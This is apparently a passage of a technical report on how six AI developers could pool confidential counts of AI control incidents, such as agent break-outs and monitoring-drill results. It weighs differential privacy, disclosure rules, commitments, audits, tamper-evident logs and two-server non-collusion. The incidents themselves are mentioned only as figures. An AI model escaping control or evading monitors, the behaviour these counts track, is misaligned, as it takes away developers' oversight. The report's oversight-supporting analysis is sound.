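Suppose a rival thinks F had either 0 or 20 incidents, each equally likely. If ε is 1, no published result can move the rival's odds beyond about 2.7 to 1, so the rival can never be more than 73 per cent sure of either number. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 52 per cent, and if ε is 5, it is over 99 per cent. Chen and colleagues give 0.1 and 0.5 as typical values, so 1 is a fairly weak setting. The limit holds even if the rival knows the other five developers' counts, so it covers every kind of subtraction described above.

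The pool's rules must define "one contribution", which is a company's entire count for the quarter under developer-level protection and a single incident under incident-level protection.

### The price of hiding a whole developer

Suppose the pool caps each count at 20. A change in one developer's count can then change the total by at most 20, and this maximum is called the sensitivity. The usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. With ε = 1, the scale is 20 and the standard deviation is √2 times that, or about 28.

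The true total is only 23. In about 15 per cent of quarters, the published total would be negative.

A single server can't add the noise for the whole pool, because it would know the amount and could subtract it. *Differential Privacy Mechanism for Prio3 and PureDpDiscreteLaplace* (Cook, 2024) describes a version for Prio3 in which each server adds enough noise by itself, in case the other adds none. When both are honest, the total includes noise from both servers, and the standard deviation rises to 40. About a quarter of the published totals would then be negative. Talwar and colleagues think the servers might be able to generate the noise together, so that it is added only once and neither learns the amount, but they leave the design to future work.

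| What the noise hides, with ε = 1 | Sensitivity | Standard deviation, one dose | Standard deviation, both servers | Figure that receives the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's whole count, capped at 20 | 20 | 28 | 40 | Total of 23 |
| A developer's position in a histogram | 2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | Each range, from 0 to 6 |
| A developer's answer to one yes-or-no question | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | Number of yeses, from 0 to 6 |
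| One incident | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | Total of 23 |

A yes-or-no question needs the least noise of the three developer-level figures, but the count of yes answers can't exceed six. The published count would be exactly right 46 per cent of the time with one dose of noise and 28 per cent with two. A reader could not reliably tell whether two developers or four had answered yes. A checklist of twenty behaviours would be too noisy to be useful. One developer could change all twenty answers, so the sensitivity would be 20 and every count would need as much noise as the total of 23.

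Repeated publication gives away more. Four quarterly totals with ε = 1 can add up to ε = 4 for the year, which lets a rival's odds move by up to a factor of 55. To keep the yearly ε at 1, the pool would have to use ε = 0.25 each quarter, which would raise the standard deviation of a single dose of noise to 113.

The noise depends on the cap, not the number of developers, so a larger pool would have a bigger total with the same noise. The six developers average 3.8 incidents each. At that average, the pool would need about 74 developers for a standard deviation of 28 to be 10 per cent of the total, or about 104 if each server added its own noise. Far fewer companies than that train frontier models.

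Developers could instead add noise to their own figures before splitting them, so that each company's noise helps to hide the others' figures. This works well when there are many contributors. McMillan, Javidbakht and colleagues (2022), in *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting*, calculate that if more than 1,000 people each add enough noise for ε = 3 on their own, the combined result has an ε of at most 1, with a one-in-a-million allowance for failure. With that allowance, their general formula doesn't apply to groups smaller than about 230.

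### The price of hiding one incident

Incident-level noise would barely affect the total. If each server adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, the combined standard deviation is about 2, so a total of 23 might come out as 21 or 25. The count already varies by about 5 from quarter to quarter by chance.

This protection would help against a journalist trying to use the total to confirm a rumour of one break-out at F, but it would do little to hide how many incidents F had. Changing F's count from 9 to 0 means removing nine incidents, and each removal can change the odds by up to a factor of e. The limit for all nine is e⁹, or about 8,100, which is too high to be of practical use. F could still estimate that the other five had 14 incidents, give or take 2.

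With only six developers, noise large enough to protect them makes the total too inaccurate to be useful. This isn't a software limitation, since Divvi Up's *Combining Privacy Preserving Telemetry with Differential Privacy* describes support for such noise in Janus, its DAP server software.

### How statistical offices protect companies

Statistical offices have long published exact totals for small groups of companies, such as the turnover of all the mines in a region. They worry about the same intruder as the pool does, a competitor that knows its own figure and subtracts it. Hundepool and colleagues describe three common rules for deciding whether a total is safe:

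- **Minimum frequency:** at least *n* companies must contribute, and *n* is normally 3. With two, each could calculate the other's figure.
- **Dominance:** the *n* largest contributors must not account for more than *k* per cent of the total.
- **The p% rule:** after subtracting the two largest contributions, what remains must be at least *p* per cent of the largest.

The p% rule measures how closely a competitor could estimate the largest contribution. The second largest contributor can make the closest estimate. In the example, C subtracts its 7 from 23 and concludes that F had at most 16 incidents. F had 9, so C's upper limit exceeds the true figure by 7, or 78 per cent.

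If C, D and F were the only members, the total would be 17. C would conclude that F had at most 10, which is too high by only 1, or 11 per cent. Here is how the two pools fare:

| Rule | All six developers (total 23) | C, D and F only (total 17) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 contributors | 6: pass | 3: pass |
| Largest has at most 90% | 39%: pass | 53%: pass |
| Two largest have at most 80% | 70%: pass | 94%: fail |
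| p% rule, *p* = 5.26 | 78%: pass | 11%: pass |
| p% rule, *p* = 10 | 78%: pass | 11%: pass |
| p% rule, *p* = 25 | 78%: pass | 11%: fail |

The values of *p* come from worked examples in the handbook. A limit of 80 per cent on the two largest contributors corresponds roughly to *p* = 25, and a limit of 95 per cent to *p* = 5.26. The three-company pool meets the 90 per cent limit on the largest contributor alone, even though C can estimate F's count to within one incident. Hundepool and colleagues consider that kind of rule inadequate for this reason and recommend the p% rule.

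Some offices require many more than three contributors. Ritchie reports in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* that ten is a common minimum and that five and twenty are also popular. Ritchie calls these higher numbers entirely subjective and finds an objective statistical basis only for three. A minimum of ten would stop the pool from publishing anything.

The full pool passes the p% rule comfortably, but the margin shrinks if companies cooperate. If A helps C, they can subtract 11 and overestimate F by only 33 per cent. If E also helps, the overestimate drops to 11 per cent. The result would also change every quarter, and the pool could fail in a quarter when C and F had nearly all the incidents.

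Applying the rule in a two-server pool is awkward because neither server sees the individual counts. A statistical office is trusted with every contribution, so it can look up the two largest. Prio3 only adds, so the servers would need a more general protocol to find and compare the two largest counts without revealing them. Such protocols are slow with millions of contributors, but speed would hardly matter with six. Withholding the total would itself reveal that one or two developers had most of the incidents.

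Hundepool and colleagues also insist that *p* stay secret. If C knew that the pool used *p* = 25, it could infer from the fact that the total was published that F had at most 16/1.25 = 12.8 incidents. Because incidents are whole numbers, this would lower C's upper limit for F from 16 to 12. Six rivals that write their rules together would struggle to keep *p* from one another, so an outside statistician would have to choose it.

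A total of zero passes the *p*% rule, because the remainder and *p* per cent of the largest count are both zero. Statistical offices designed the rule to protect large contributors to figures such as turnover. The pool would need a separate rule for zero totals, or would have to accept that the public may learn when every member reported zero for a quarter.

### Publishing less, or less often

The simplest remedy is to publish once a year. There would be fewer totals to compare, and rivals would learn about events that were several months old. Annual totals are also safer for rare incidents. If a severe type happens once a quarter on average across the industry, about 37 per cent of quarterly totals would be zero, compared with 2 per cent of annual ones. Publishing annually wouldn't stop subtraction, though, and if each company's share of the incidents stayed the same, the p% result would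 still be 78 per cent. It also wouldn't make developer-level noise practical, since the cap would have to rise to about 80 and the noise would grow with it.

The pool could also publish a band instead of a number. With "20 to 29 incidents", F would learn only that the other five had between 11 and 20. In the three-company pool, "10 to 19" would let C conclude that F had at most 12, an overestimate of 33 per cent, which would pass at *p* = 25. If F left and the band dropped from "20 to 29" to "10 to 19", an observer who assumed that nothing else had changed could place F's count only between 1 and 19. However, a band hides most changes in the trend. It would hide a rise from 21 to 29 but make a rise from 29 to 30 look important.

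Publishing only whether the total passed a threshold reveals even less. If the published result is that there were more than 20 incidents, F learns that the other five had at least 12 between them. That may be enough for a government that wants to know when to open an inquiry. The threshold should be well above the counts that one or two developers are likely to have. If the threshold were one incident, a "no" would reveal that every developer had none, just as a total of zero does.

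Under DAP, bands and thresholds don't protect the developers from the collector, which still sees the exact total. So the collector shouldn't be a developer, or an auditor or adviser that knows several developers' counts.

Fixed membership would prevent most comparisons of totals over time that could expose one company's count. The pool could publish only when all six members have reported, and allow companies to join or leave once a year. If a member leaves, the pool could wait until others are ready to join. If G and H replace F, for example, the change in the total depends on all three companies' counts, and no one can separate them without further information. This works only if the pool never publishes a bridging figure to make the old and new totals comparable, although analysts would certainly ask for one.

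Developer-level differential privacy would be practical only with more contributors. The size of the Open Secure AI Alliance suggests that a large enough group might be possible if the pool admits companies that run AI agents as well as those that train the models. If 100 companies averaged one incident each and the cap were 5, the standard deviation would be 7 with noise added once and 10 with noise added twice, against a total of 100. An error of 10 per cent would be tolerable. However, F's 9 incidents would be counted as 5, and the total would describe ordinary business users more than frontier developers. Publishing a separate exact total for the six frontier developers could again give away individual developers' counts.

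### Which statistics survive

The total number of incidents and the total agent-hours are the safest figures to publish exactly. Both pass the p% rule for the full group, agent-hours by an even wider margin. After subtracting F's 13 million hours and C's 10 million, 17 million remain, or 131 per cent of F's figure. The developers would have to accept that every member learns the combined figures of the other five, and competition law might require more protection than the p% rule does. An annual total would be safer than a quarterly one. The pool could treat monitoring drills the same way. If each developer ran 20 drills, it could publish how many of the 120 the monitors caught.

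Developers can publish how many of them have seen a behaviour if they report only whether the number reaches a threshold. If the published result is "at least three of six", no company can use its own answer to work out how any particular rival answered. Publishing the exact number is riskier because a count of zero, one, five or six would let at least one company work out all the answers.

A histogram of failure rates is harder to defend. It shows all six results in coarse form without names, and people in the industry could probably guess who had the worst one. Six developers could reasonably publish at most two wide ranges, above and below an agreed pass mark. If all six passed, the histogram would reveal that each company had passed, which none of them would mind.

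The pool couldn't publish most breakdowns by cause or by type of work. With 23 incidents spread over six developers and five causes, many categories would have only one or two contributors, fewer than even the minimum of three. The pool would have to withhold the totals for those categories, and then withhold others so that nobody could calculate the missing totals by subtraction. Engineers would lose the figures that could best help them decide which weakness to fix first.

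## Whether the inputs are true and the total is correct

A total that is safe to publish can still be wrong, because a developer submitted a false figure or because a server added the figures up wrongly. Someone who calls a total "verified" may mean any of three things:

| Claim | How it could fail in the example | What Prio3 guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Every submission is well formed | F submits 5,000, far above the agreed limit | The servers reject the report, if both follow the protocol and keep their secret test key from the developers |
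| Every submission is true | F submits 0 instead of 9 | Nothing |
| The total is the sum of the submissions | Server 1 adds 10 to its partial sum | The sum is right if both servers follow the protocol, but either one can change it |

Privacy requires only one honest server, but a correct sum requires both servers to be honest, and a true total also requires six honest developers. Barnes and colleagues use "verifiability" in a narrow sense, to mean that if the servers are honest, cheating contributors can affect the total only by choosing which valid figures to submit. Geoghegan and colleagues write that a check can show that a figure is "valid, not that it is true".

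### What a false zero does

If F submits 0 instead of 9, the false count passes every check. The total drops from 23 to 14, and the pooled rate from 0.575 to 0.35 incidents per million agent-hours. C, with 7 incidents in 10 million hours, now appears to have twice the pooled rate. At a rate of 0.35, chance alone would produce 7 or more incidents in about 7 per cent of quarters, compared with 35 per cent at the true rate. C might spend heavily on improving controls that are already close to average.

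A trusted central party would probably question F's zero, as it would have questioned D's near misses. At the other five developers' combined rate, F would have about 6.7 incidents in 13 million hours, and would have none by chance in about one quarter out of 850.

F can add 9 to the published 14 to get the true total, so its own lie doesn't mislead it. A participant might lie in this way because it wants the correct result and wants the others not to have it, a motive that Nix (2012) calls "exclusivity" in *Efficient Incentive Compatible Secure Data Sharing*. Kantarcioglu and Jiang (2013), in *Incentive Compatible Privacy-preserving Data Analysis*, study which joint computations can make telling the truth every participant's best choice. An exact sum is unlikely to do this, because any contributor can correct for its own lie afterwards.

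Publishing only a threshold result slightly discourages lying, because a developer that lies may not learn the true result. Suppose the pool publishes only whether at least three developers have seen a behaviour, and developer F has seen it but answers no. If the result is "fewer than three", F can't tell whether the true number is exactly three or lower.

### Which motives secrecy removes

Most of a developer's reasons for hiding its incident count apply only if somebody can see it. If customers, plaintiffs and investors can't, F has little to lose by truthfully reporting 9 incidents. It also has little to lose by falsely reporting 0, because nobody can catch it, so its choice depends on its other motives.

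A developer may submit a false figure to lower or raise the total. If a government has promised an inquiry when the industry exceeds 20 incidents, F can prevent it by falsely reporting zero. If A submits 12 instead of 4, the pooled rate rises to 0.775, and A can advertise its true rate of 0.50 as 35 per cent below the industry's instead of 13 per cent below. A developer that doesn't trust the servers may also submit a low figure in case someone later recombines the shares and sees it.

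Banks had a similar mixture of motives when they submitted figures for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate based on what a panel of banks reported they would pay to borrow. The Wheatley Review (2012), a British government inquiry into the benchmark, found that publishing each bank's figure daily encouraged banks to submit low figures, since a high figure could make a bank look less creditworthy. It recommended delaying publication by at least three months. But the review's earlier discussion paper noted that banks also submitted false figures to support their trading positions. Delaying publication doesn't remove this motive, because a trader who profits from a lower benchmark gains whether or not anyone sees the bank's figure.

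The plan hid the individual figures from the market, but LIBOR's administrator still received each one immediately and the financial regulator could inspect them. An AI pool with two servers would also hide the individual figures, but no one would receive them or be able to inspect them.

LIBOR had another defence that a plain sum lacks. According to *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013), the collecting agent discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the submissions before averaging the rest, so that no single bank could move the result much. This works less well in a small group, and some LIBOR panels had only six banks. If the AI pool dropped its highest and lowest counts, the average would be 3.5 incidents with honest inputs and 1.75 with F's false zero. That is a fall of 50 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the plain average. Dropping the extremes would keep an absurdly high number from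 F out of the average, but it would make F's false zero more damaging.

### Whether confidentiality makes people more candid

The best evidence that it does comes from Danish aviation. In 1997 freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. By 1998 the authority was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors. In August 2001 a new law made reporting mandatory, made it illegal for the authority to disclose reports, and barred prosecutions based on them. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 per cent over the next two years, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

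The fall after 1997 is more useful evidence about the effect of confidentiality than the later rise. The main change in 1997 was the loss of confidentiality, although a drop in one small country could have had other causes. The 2001 law changed three things at once, so the rise that followed could be due as much to the legal duty as to the confidentiality.

Both figures support the claim that people report more when outsiders can't read their reports, but they don't show that people stay honest when nobody can, because specialists at the Danish authority read every report. Pilots and air traffic controllers also reported separately, so a pilot who left something out risked being contradicted by a controller. The reporters were individuals afraid of prosecution or the press, whereas a company's lawyers may approve its quarterly figure line by line.

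Confidentiality would probably make developers more willing to submit honest figures, but readers of the total can't know whether they did unless someone can check at least some of the figures.

### A commitment that an auditor can open

An auditor who visits F after a quarter ends can count 9 incidents in its incident log, but that doesn't show that F submitted 9. F could have sent the servers a zero and then shown the auditor an accurate log.

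A commitment closes this gap by fixing a number at submission without revealing it, while letting its owner disclose it later. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) describes a common version, the Pedersen commitment. Multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers.

A toy version uses the public numbers 64 and 122 and arithmetic modulo 607. To commit to a number *x*, F picks a random number *r* from 0 to 100 and publishes 64^*x* × 122^*r*. The powers repeat after 101 steps, which matches the modulus used for the shares. An audit would go like this:

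1. F commits to each of its two shares. For the share 35 it picks *r* = 30 and gets 512. For the share 75 it picks *r* = 50 and gets 448. It signs both commitments and posts them where all members can see them.
2. F sends each server its share and the matching random number. The server checks them against the commitment and refuses the report if they don't fit.
3. Anyone can multiply 512 by 448 to get 537 modulo 607. This is a commitment to F's count, because 35 + 75 is 9 modulo 101.
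4. After the quarter, the auditor asks F to open it. F reveals the count, 9, and the sum of its random numbers, 80. The auditor confirms that 64^9 × 122^80 is 537.
5. The auditor compares the 9 with F's records and announces only whether they match.

Nobody can learn the count from the 537 alone, since every possible count fits it with some random number. To claim a different count later, F would have to find the random number that makes that count fit, which is easy modulo 607 but infeasible with the numbers that real systems use. Prio3 doesn't include such commitments, so the pool would have to add them and pay cryptographers to review the combination.

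The audit reveals F's exact count to the auditor. If one firm audited all six developers every quarter, it would see every count, which would reintroduce a trusted central party, though one with no control over the published total. Five audits in one quarter would be enough, because the firm could subtract those five counts from the published total to get the sixth.

The pool could instead audit one randomly chosen developer each quarter. If the auditor may also open earlier commitments, a developer that lies every quarter gets caught at its first audit. Its chance of avoiding selection for two years is (5/6)^8, or about 23 per cent. The auditor would still build up a history of several companies' counts. Giving each developer its own auditor would avoid this, and the signatories of the White House accord already have to hire auditors. Each auditor would see only its own client's figure,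 but would depend on that client for fees and might interpret the definitions generously. The Wheatley Review wanted auditors of LIBOR submissions to follow common written guidance, which would help here too.

### Logs that a developer can't quietly edit

An auditor can only compare a submission with the records that F provides, and F could delete eight incidents before the visit. Tamper-evident logging makes this detectable:

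1. Whenever F's systems record an event, they hash the entry together with the hash of the previous entry. Each hash therefore depends on everything before it.
2. Every day F sends the latest hash to somebody outside the company, such as the auditor.
3. At the audit, the auditor recomputes the hashes from the log. If F has changed or removed an old entry, the result no longer matches the hash it sent at the time.

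A hash reveals nothing useful about the events if each entry includes some random digits, so the outsider learns only that the log exists and is growing. But during the audit, the auditor reads the entries, which are much more sensitive than a count.

F could avoid showing the log by using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a claim is true. Here the claim would be that the number F committed to equals the number of entries labelled "control incident" in the log with a particular hash. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) develops proofs of this type that let a developer prove a model's evaluation result without revealing the model's weights. For a shared evaluation, such a proof could replace trust in the developer's word, although somebody would still have to confirm that the tested model is the one in use.

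None of this helps if an incident never enters the log. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that US hospitals' own systems missed half of the harm to patients that outside reviewers had identified, often because the hospitals defined harm narrowly. TechTarget gives the share missed as 49 per cent, down from 86 per cent in a 2012 study. Another HHS OIG report, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, counted 15 recorded events that hospitals had to report to outside bodies, of which they reported 5. A developer could therefore report zero incidents because it lied, defined incidents narrowly or failed to look, and the total would be equally wrong in each case.

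The log should record raw events, such as commands and network connections, as they happen, so that the auditor can search for incidents the developer missed or mislabelled. Random sampling wouldn't find many. With 9 incidents in 13 million agent-hours, a random 1 per cent of the hours would have only about a 9 per cent chance of including any of them. The auditor would do better to concentrate on hacking evaluations and other risky work, but it would then see some of the developer's most closely guarded material.

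LIBOR's reformers had the same difficulty with figures that rested on judgement. According to the Wheatley Review's *Independent review into LIBOR published*, they wanted banks to support their submissions with evidence of real transactions, and they wanted rates with too few transactions to be dropped. A pool could similarly collect only figures that developers can derive from their logs.

### Checking against incidents that became public

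Some incidents become public whatever the developer does, because a breached company, a researcher or a journalist discloses them. If the press reports one of F's incidents, the pool could ask F to prove that the count it committed to for that quarter was at least 1. F can do this with another zero-knowledge proof, without an auditor. The proof reveals nothing new except whether F had told the truth.

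Comparing submissions with publicly known incidents is much better at catching a false zero than a moderate understatement. Suppose F had 9 incidents, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming public. If F submits 0, a single public incident would contradict it, and the chance of at least one is about 61 per cent. If F submits 3, four incidents would have to become public, and the chance of that is less than 1 per cent. F could also argue that a public incident didn't meet the definition or belonged to another quarter.

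### Penalties for false figures

A developer that cares only about money will lie if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the auditor checks one of six developers each quarter, a false figure has a 1 in 6 chance of being audited that quarter. To deter lying, the penalty would have to be more than six times the gain, though it could be smaller if later audits reopened old commitments.

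The penalty should apply to false figures, never to high ones. Danish law made that distinction by punishing people who failed to report and protecting those who did. Without that protection, reporting can fall. The aviation journalist Moxon describes how prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court after an airliner had to abandon its take-off in Amsterdam in 1998. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, blames the case for a 50 per cent drop, apparently in incident reports.

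The pool would also have to punish members carefully, because a punishment could reveal a member's data. Expelling F would let observers compare the totals before and after. Correcting the old total from 14 to 23 and naming F would reveal that F had at least 9 incidents. Fining F and delaying the correction until the annual figures would reveal less, but the other members would have to accept for several months a total that the auditor knew was wrong.

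### When a server changes the total

Even if all six developers are honest, either server can falsify the result. In the example, server 1's partial sum is 79 and server 2's is 45. If server 1 reports 89 instead, the collector adds 89 and 45 to get 134, which is 33 modulo 101, so the pool announces 33 incidents instead of 23. Server 1 can raise the result by exactly 10 without knowing any developer's count or the true total. The false total is believable, and Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that a server can alter the result in this way without detection.

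A server can also remove one developer's report, such as F's, by sending a false message during the validity check so that F's proof seems to fail. Both servers then drop the report, the total is 14, and server 2 would conclude that F had cheated. It would be clumsy for server 1 to leave F's share out of its own sum instead, because it would send 44 and the total would come out as 89. A dishonest server could also give F the secret test key, which would let F forge a proof for a figure far above the limit.

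Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh knowingly accepted this weakness, partly because stronger protection would reduce privacy somewhat. They suggest that people could remove a faulty server by other means, since there are only a few servers and everyone knows who runs them. That is reasonable once somebody has identified the faulty server, but here nobody would know that anything was wrong.

Running the calculation twice would catch accidents, such as a software bug or a damaged file, but not a dishonest operator, who could add 10 each time and get the same wrong total of 33.

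A small group can do better by agreeing on a secret multiplier. Suppose the six developers choose 7 and don't tell the servers. Each submits its count as usual, then submits 7 times its count with new random numbers. The second total should be 7 × 23 = 161, which is 60 modulo 101. If server 1 has raised the first total to 33, the developers will expect a second total of 7 × 33 = 231, which is 29 modulo 101, but they will get 60. To escape detection, server 1 would have to add 70 to its second sum, and it can't work out that number without knowing the multiplier. With real field sizes, a guess would almost never succeed.

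The developers need a new multiplier every quarter because the two totals reveal the old one. The check wouldn't work if any developer gave the multiplier to a server. It also wouldn't show who caused a mismatch, and a developer could cause one by submitting the wrong second figure.

### Making the servers prove their sums

The commitments that let an auditor check F's count can also show whether a server added correctly. Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, use them this way in a two-server system for training intrusion detectors. With server 1's shares from the example, the commitments are:

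| Developer | Share sent to server 1 | Random number | Public commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 21 | 524 |
| B | 13 | 68 | 565 |
| C | 90 | 5 | 388 |
| D | 22 | 90 | 329 |
| E | 64 | 44 | 562 |
| F | 35 | 30 | 512 |
| **Combined** | **79 (sum)** | **56 (sum)** | **527 (product)** |

Server 1 publishes the two sums, 79 and 56. Anyone can multiply the six commitments to get 527 and confirm that 64^79 × 122^56 is also 527 modulo 607. If server 1 claims 89 instead of 79, the calculation gives 26, so everyone can see that server 1 is at fault. *Audit-or-Cast* (2026) proposes the same test for elections, where a failed check proves that a particular vote-counter cheated.

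If both partial sums are public, the collector can't misstate the total either. But a pool that publishes only a band or a threshold can't publish the partial sums, because anyone could add them to get the exact total. The collector would have to run the check privately, and the developers would have to trust it to publish the right result.

The commitments prove that a server added the accepted reports correctly, but not that it was right to accept or reject them. Aljumaily and colleagues do not solve this problem, and their software is a prototype that uses numbers too small to be secure. This problem matters less in a pool of six, because the members can refuse to publish a total unless both servers have accepted all six reports. A dishonest server could then block publication but couldn't secretly remove F from the total.

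The members would still want to know who was responsible for a blocked total. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2026) explain in *TAPAS* that in earlier two-server systems, an honest server can't tell whether a developer sent bad data or the other server falsely reported a failure. In their design, the parties sign what they send before the servers combine anything, so a server that cheats leaves evidence against itself. They built it for training AI models on data from many contributors, but in a pool of six, the signed evidence could settle a dispute between rivals who each suspect the other's choice of server.

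## What non-collusion requires, and who could run the two servers

Signed evidence can show which of two servers cheated the other, but it doesn't help if the operators cheat together or if someone else obtains both sets of shares. *Silent Guardians* (2026), a paper on a different two-server protocol, says the assumption that this won't happen is inherent in such designs.

### Two sets of shares that must never meet

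Non-collusion means that nobody except the developer that sent a report ever has both of its shares in readable form, while the servers are working or afterwards. Anyone who sees both of F's shares from the example, 35 and 75, can recover its count of 9.

Only one server has to be honest for the six counts to stay secret, so they would be safe even if server 2 posted all its shares on a public website. But the developers would then be relying on server 1's operator alone, as they would on a trusted central party.

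*P²RAG* (2026) defines non-collusion as the servers sharing nothing beyond what the protocol requires. That definition is too narrow for a pool, because the secret shares can be combined even if neither operator intends it. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that two aggregators can defeat the privacy of reports "purposefully or accidentally".

*P²RAG* also repeats the reasons that Microsoft researchers gave in 2011 for expecting two servers not to collude. Collusion may be physically infeasible, cost too much, break the law or conflict with the operators' business interests. With only six developers, feasibility and cost would not prevent collusion, because one server could send the other everything it needed in a very short message. In the Covid-19 system that Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes, one server's share of each report was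 a random 32-byte seed, from which the server regenerated everything else it needed. If the pool did the same, that server's shares of a quarter's six reports would total 192 bytes, which an employee could read out over the telephone.

### How the shares could come together

The two operators could agree to exchange their shares. Prio3's servers have to send each other messages to check every validity proof, and the engineers who run them need to talk when something breaks, so contact between the operators is normal. The servers in *Silent Guardians* don't need to communicate, so contact between their operators is harder to explain.

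One intruder could also break into both servers. Suppose each server has a 2 per cent chance of a break-in each year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 0.04 per cent. Now suppose both servers run the same program, and each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that somebody finds a flaw in it and uses it against both. The shared program then accounts for more than nine-tenths of the risk that both are broken into.

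The operators could run two separately written programs instead. Two examples are Janus, from the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG, the non-profit behind the Divvi Up service), and Daphne, from Cloudflare. Geoghegan (2024), in *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*, reports that the two have quite different architectures and that automatic tests check whether they work together. Separately written programs can still depend on the same library. Lib.rs (2023) lists a single Prio library that served the Covid system and also supports DAP, so the operators should also compare their programs' components.

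A shared supplier is just as dangerous. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of two servers that store unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, which could then combine them. The Covid system avoided this by running one aggregator on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's (Geoghegan 2022, *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*). An AI pool could not safely copy that arrangement, because Amazon and Google would be contributors. Microsoft, which owns the other very large cloud business, also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

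Using two clouds also made mistakes more likely. A program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times before it could reach Google's storage, and Geoghegan warns that each account and permission could have introduced a security hole. Six quarterly reports need so little computing that each operator could instead use a small machine of its own and keep it switched off between quarters.

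Old shares remain dangerous because intruders can combine matching shares even if they break into the two servers years apart. With the same 2 per cent annual risk, if both operators kept their shares for ten years, the chance that intruders would get into both servers is about 3.3 per cent. If the operators cleared their servers every year, the chance of intruders getting a matching pair over the same ten years would be about 0.4 per cent. A ten-year-old incident count would be of little use to a rival, but it might still matter in a lawsuit.

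Talwar and colleagues designed Apple's servers to keep nothing after a collection ends, so that an attacker would have to break into both at nearly the same time. In a pool of six developers, all could submit on the same morning and both servers could delete their shares that evening. But nobody can prove that no copy of a deleted file survives, and backups are easy to forget.

Under DAP, a leader that kept every upload might eventually be able to read all the counts without the helper's cooperation. The leader passes on the helper's shares in encrypted form, and DAP's default encryption uses an elliptic curve, X25519, that a large enough quantum computer could break. The pool should choose encryption designed to resist quantum computers, or have developers send the helper its shares directly.

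### Why the developers would not find out

If the operators combined their shares, every report would still pass its validity check and the published total would still be 23. Developers can use a secret multiplier to detect a server that changes the total, but copying a share changes nothing they can measure. An operator's access logs might record the copying, but the operator controls them.

A developer would probably learn that the servers had colluded only from a whistle-blower or from a rival that knew its confidential figures. Developer F, for example, might hear that a competitor's salesperson had quoted F's count of 9 to a customer. Even then, F could not easily tell whether the number came from the servers, its auditor or its own staff.

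If the two operators colluded, they would know no more than a trusted central party would. But the developers would have joined believing that nobody could read their figures, so they might have submitted figures they would never have shown to a central party, and they would have had no reason to agree on rules for who may see them.

### How Firefox, the Covid system and Apple chose operators

The best-documented case is Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, began testing Prio in 2018. Mozilla's *Testing Privacy-Preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2018) explains that without Prio, users had to trust Mozilla not to misuse their data, lose it in a breach or hand it over if compelled, and that a real deployment would need a third party to keep Mozilla honest.

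Mozilla chose ISRG, a Californian non-profit best known for Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites, to run the second server. Each browser sends one share to ISRG and the other to Mozilla, which also combines the two sums (Pitman, 2023, *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*).

Independent parties willing to run the second server are scarce. In *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, Jones and Geoghegan (2026) call finding one the hardest barrier to deployment and say it has stopped most would-be deployments. Both write for ISRG, which offers to run the second server, so they have a service to promote. But ISRG has processed more than 4.5 billion reports for Firefox and other applications, so it has more practical experience of the problem than almost anyone.

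Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) justifies the choice of ISRG on the grounds that ISRG had staked its reputation on running the service faithfully, and so would have a strong incentive to refuse if Mozilla asked it to cheat. The announcement mentions no contractual penalties or outside audits.

ISRG does have a lot to lose, since Let's Encrypt is useful only while browsers trust its certificates. However, Mozilla makes one of those browsers, and the two organisations are close. ISRG's *About Internet Security Research Group* names Mozilla as a founding sponsor and lists a Mozilla employee, Vicky Chin, among its eight directors. When ISRG welcomed Chin, it said Mozilla had had a consistent role on the board since the founding. Eric Rescorla, one of ISRG's two founding directors, was the Firefox team's chief technology officer when Mozilla first tested Prio and is now a co-author of the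 DAP draft. None of this is evidence that anyone has combined shares, but ISRG would struggle to call itself independent of Mozilla by the standards expected of an accounting firm and its client.

Aragon made a similar point in *"Privacy-Preserving" Attribution* in 2024, when Mozilla began using the system to measure advertising, complaining that only social measures protected users because Mozilla and ISRG "could trivially collude". The point about collusion is correct, since the two servers could recombine their shares with a single addition. Aragon also claimed that one server could see what each browser did, but this is wrong because each server has only shares.

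The privacy group noyb raised a different objection in its formal complaint against Mozilla, telling Austria's data protection authority that Firefox was tracking users without their consent, as Reuters' *Mozilla hit with privacy complaint over Firefox user tracking* (2024) reported. Aragon's objection is more relevant to developers because they would join a pool by choice.

The Covid system split the work among more organisations. From 2020, it collected statistics from phones that warned their owners of contact with an infected person. Five organisations ran servers in the United States:

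| Organisation | What its server did |
|---|---|
| Apple and Google | Each received encrypted shares from its own phones, removed identifying details and passed them on |
| ISRG | Added up one set of shares |
| National Cancer Institute, a US government agency | Added up the other set |
| MITRE, a non-profit that works mainly for the US government | Combined the two sums for health authorities |

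According to ISRG, the phones encrypted one share with a key from ISRG and the other with a key from the National Institutes of Health, the cancer institute's parent body. Apple and Google could therefore pass the shares on without reading them. Their white paper requires independent parties to run the two aggregators and "assumes that those parties will not collude". The only support it gives for this assumption is the names of the organisations.

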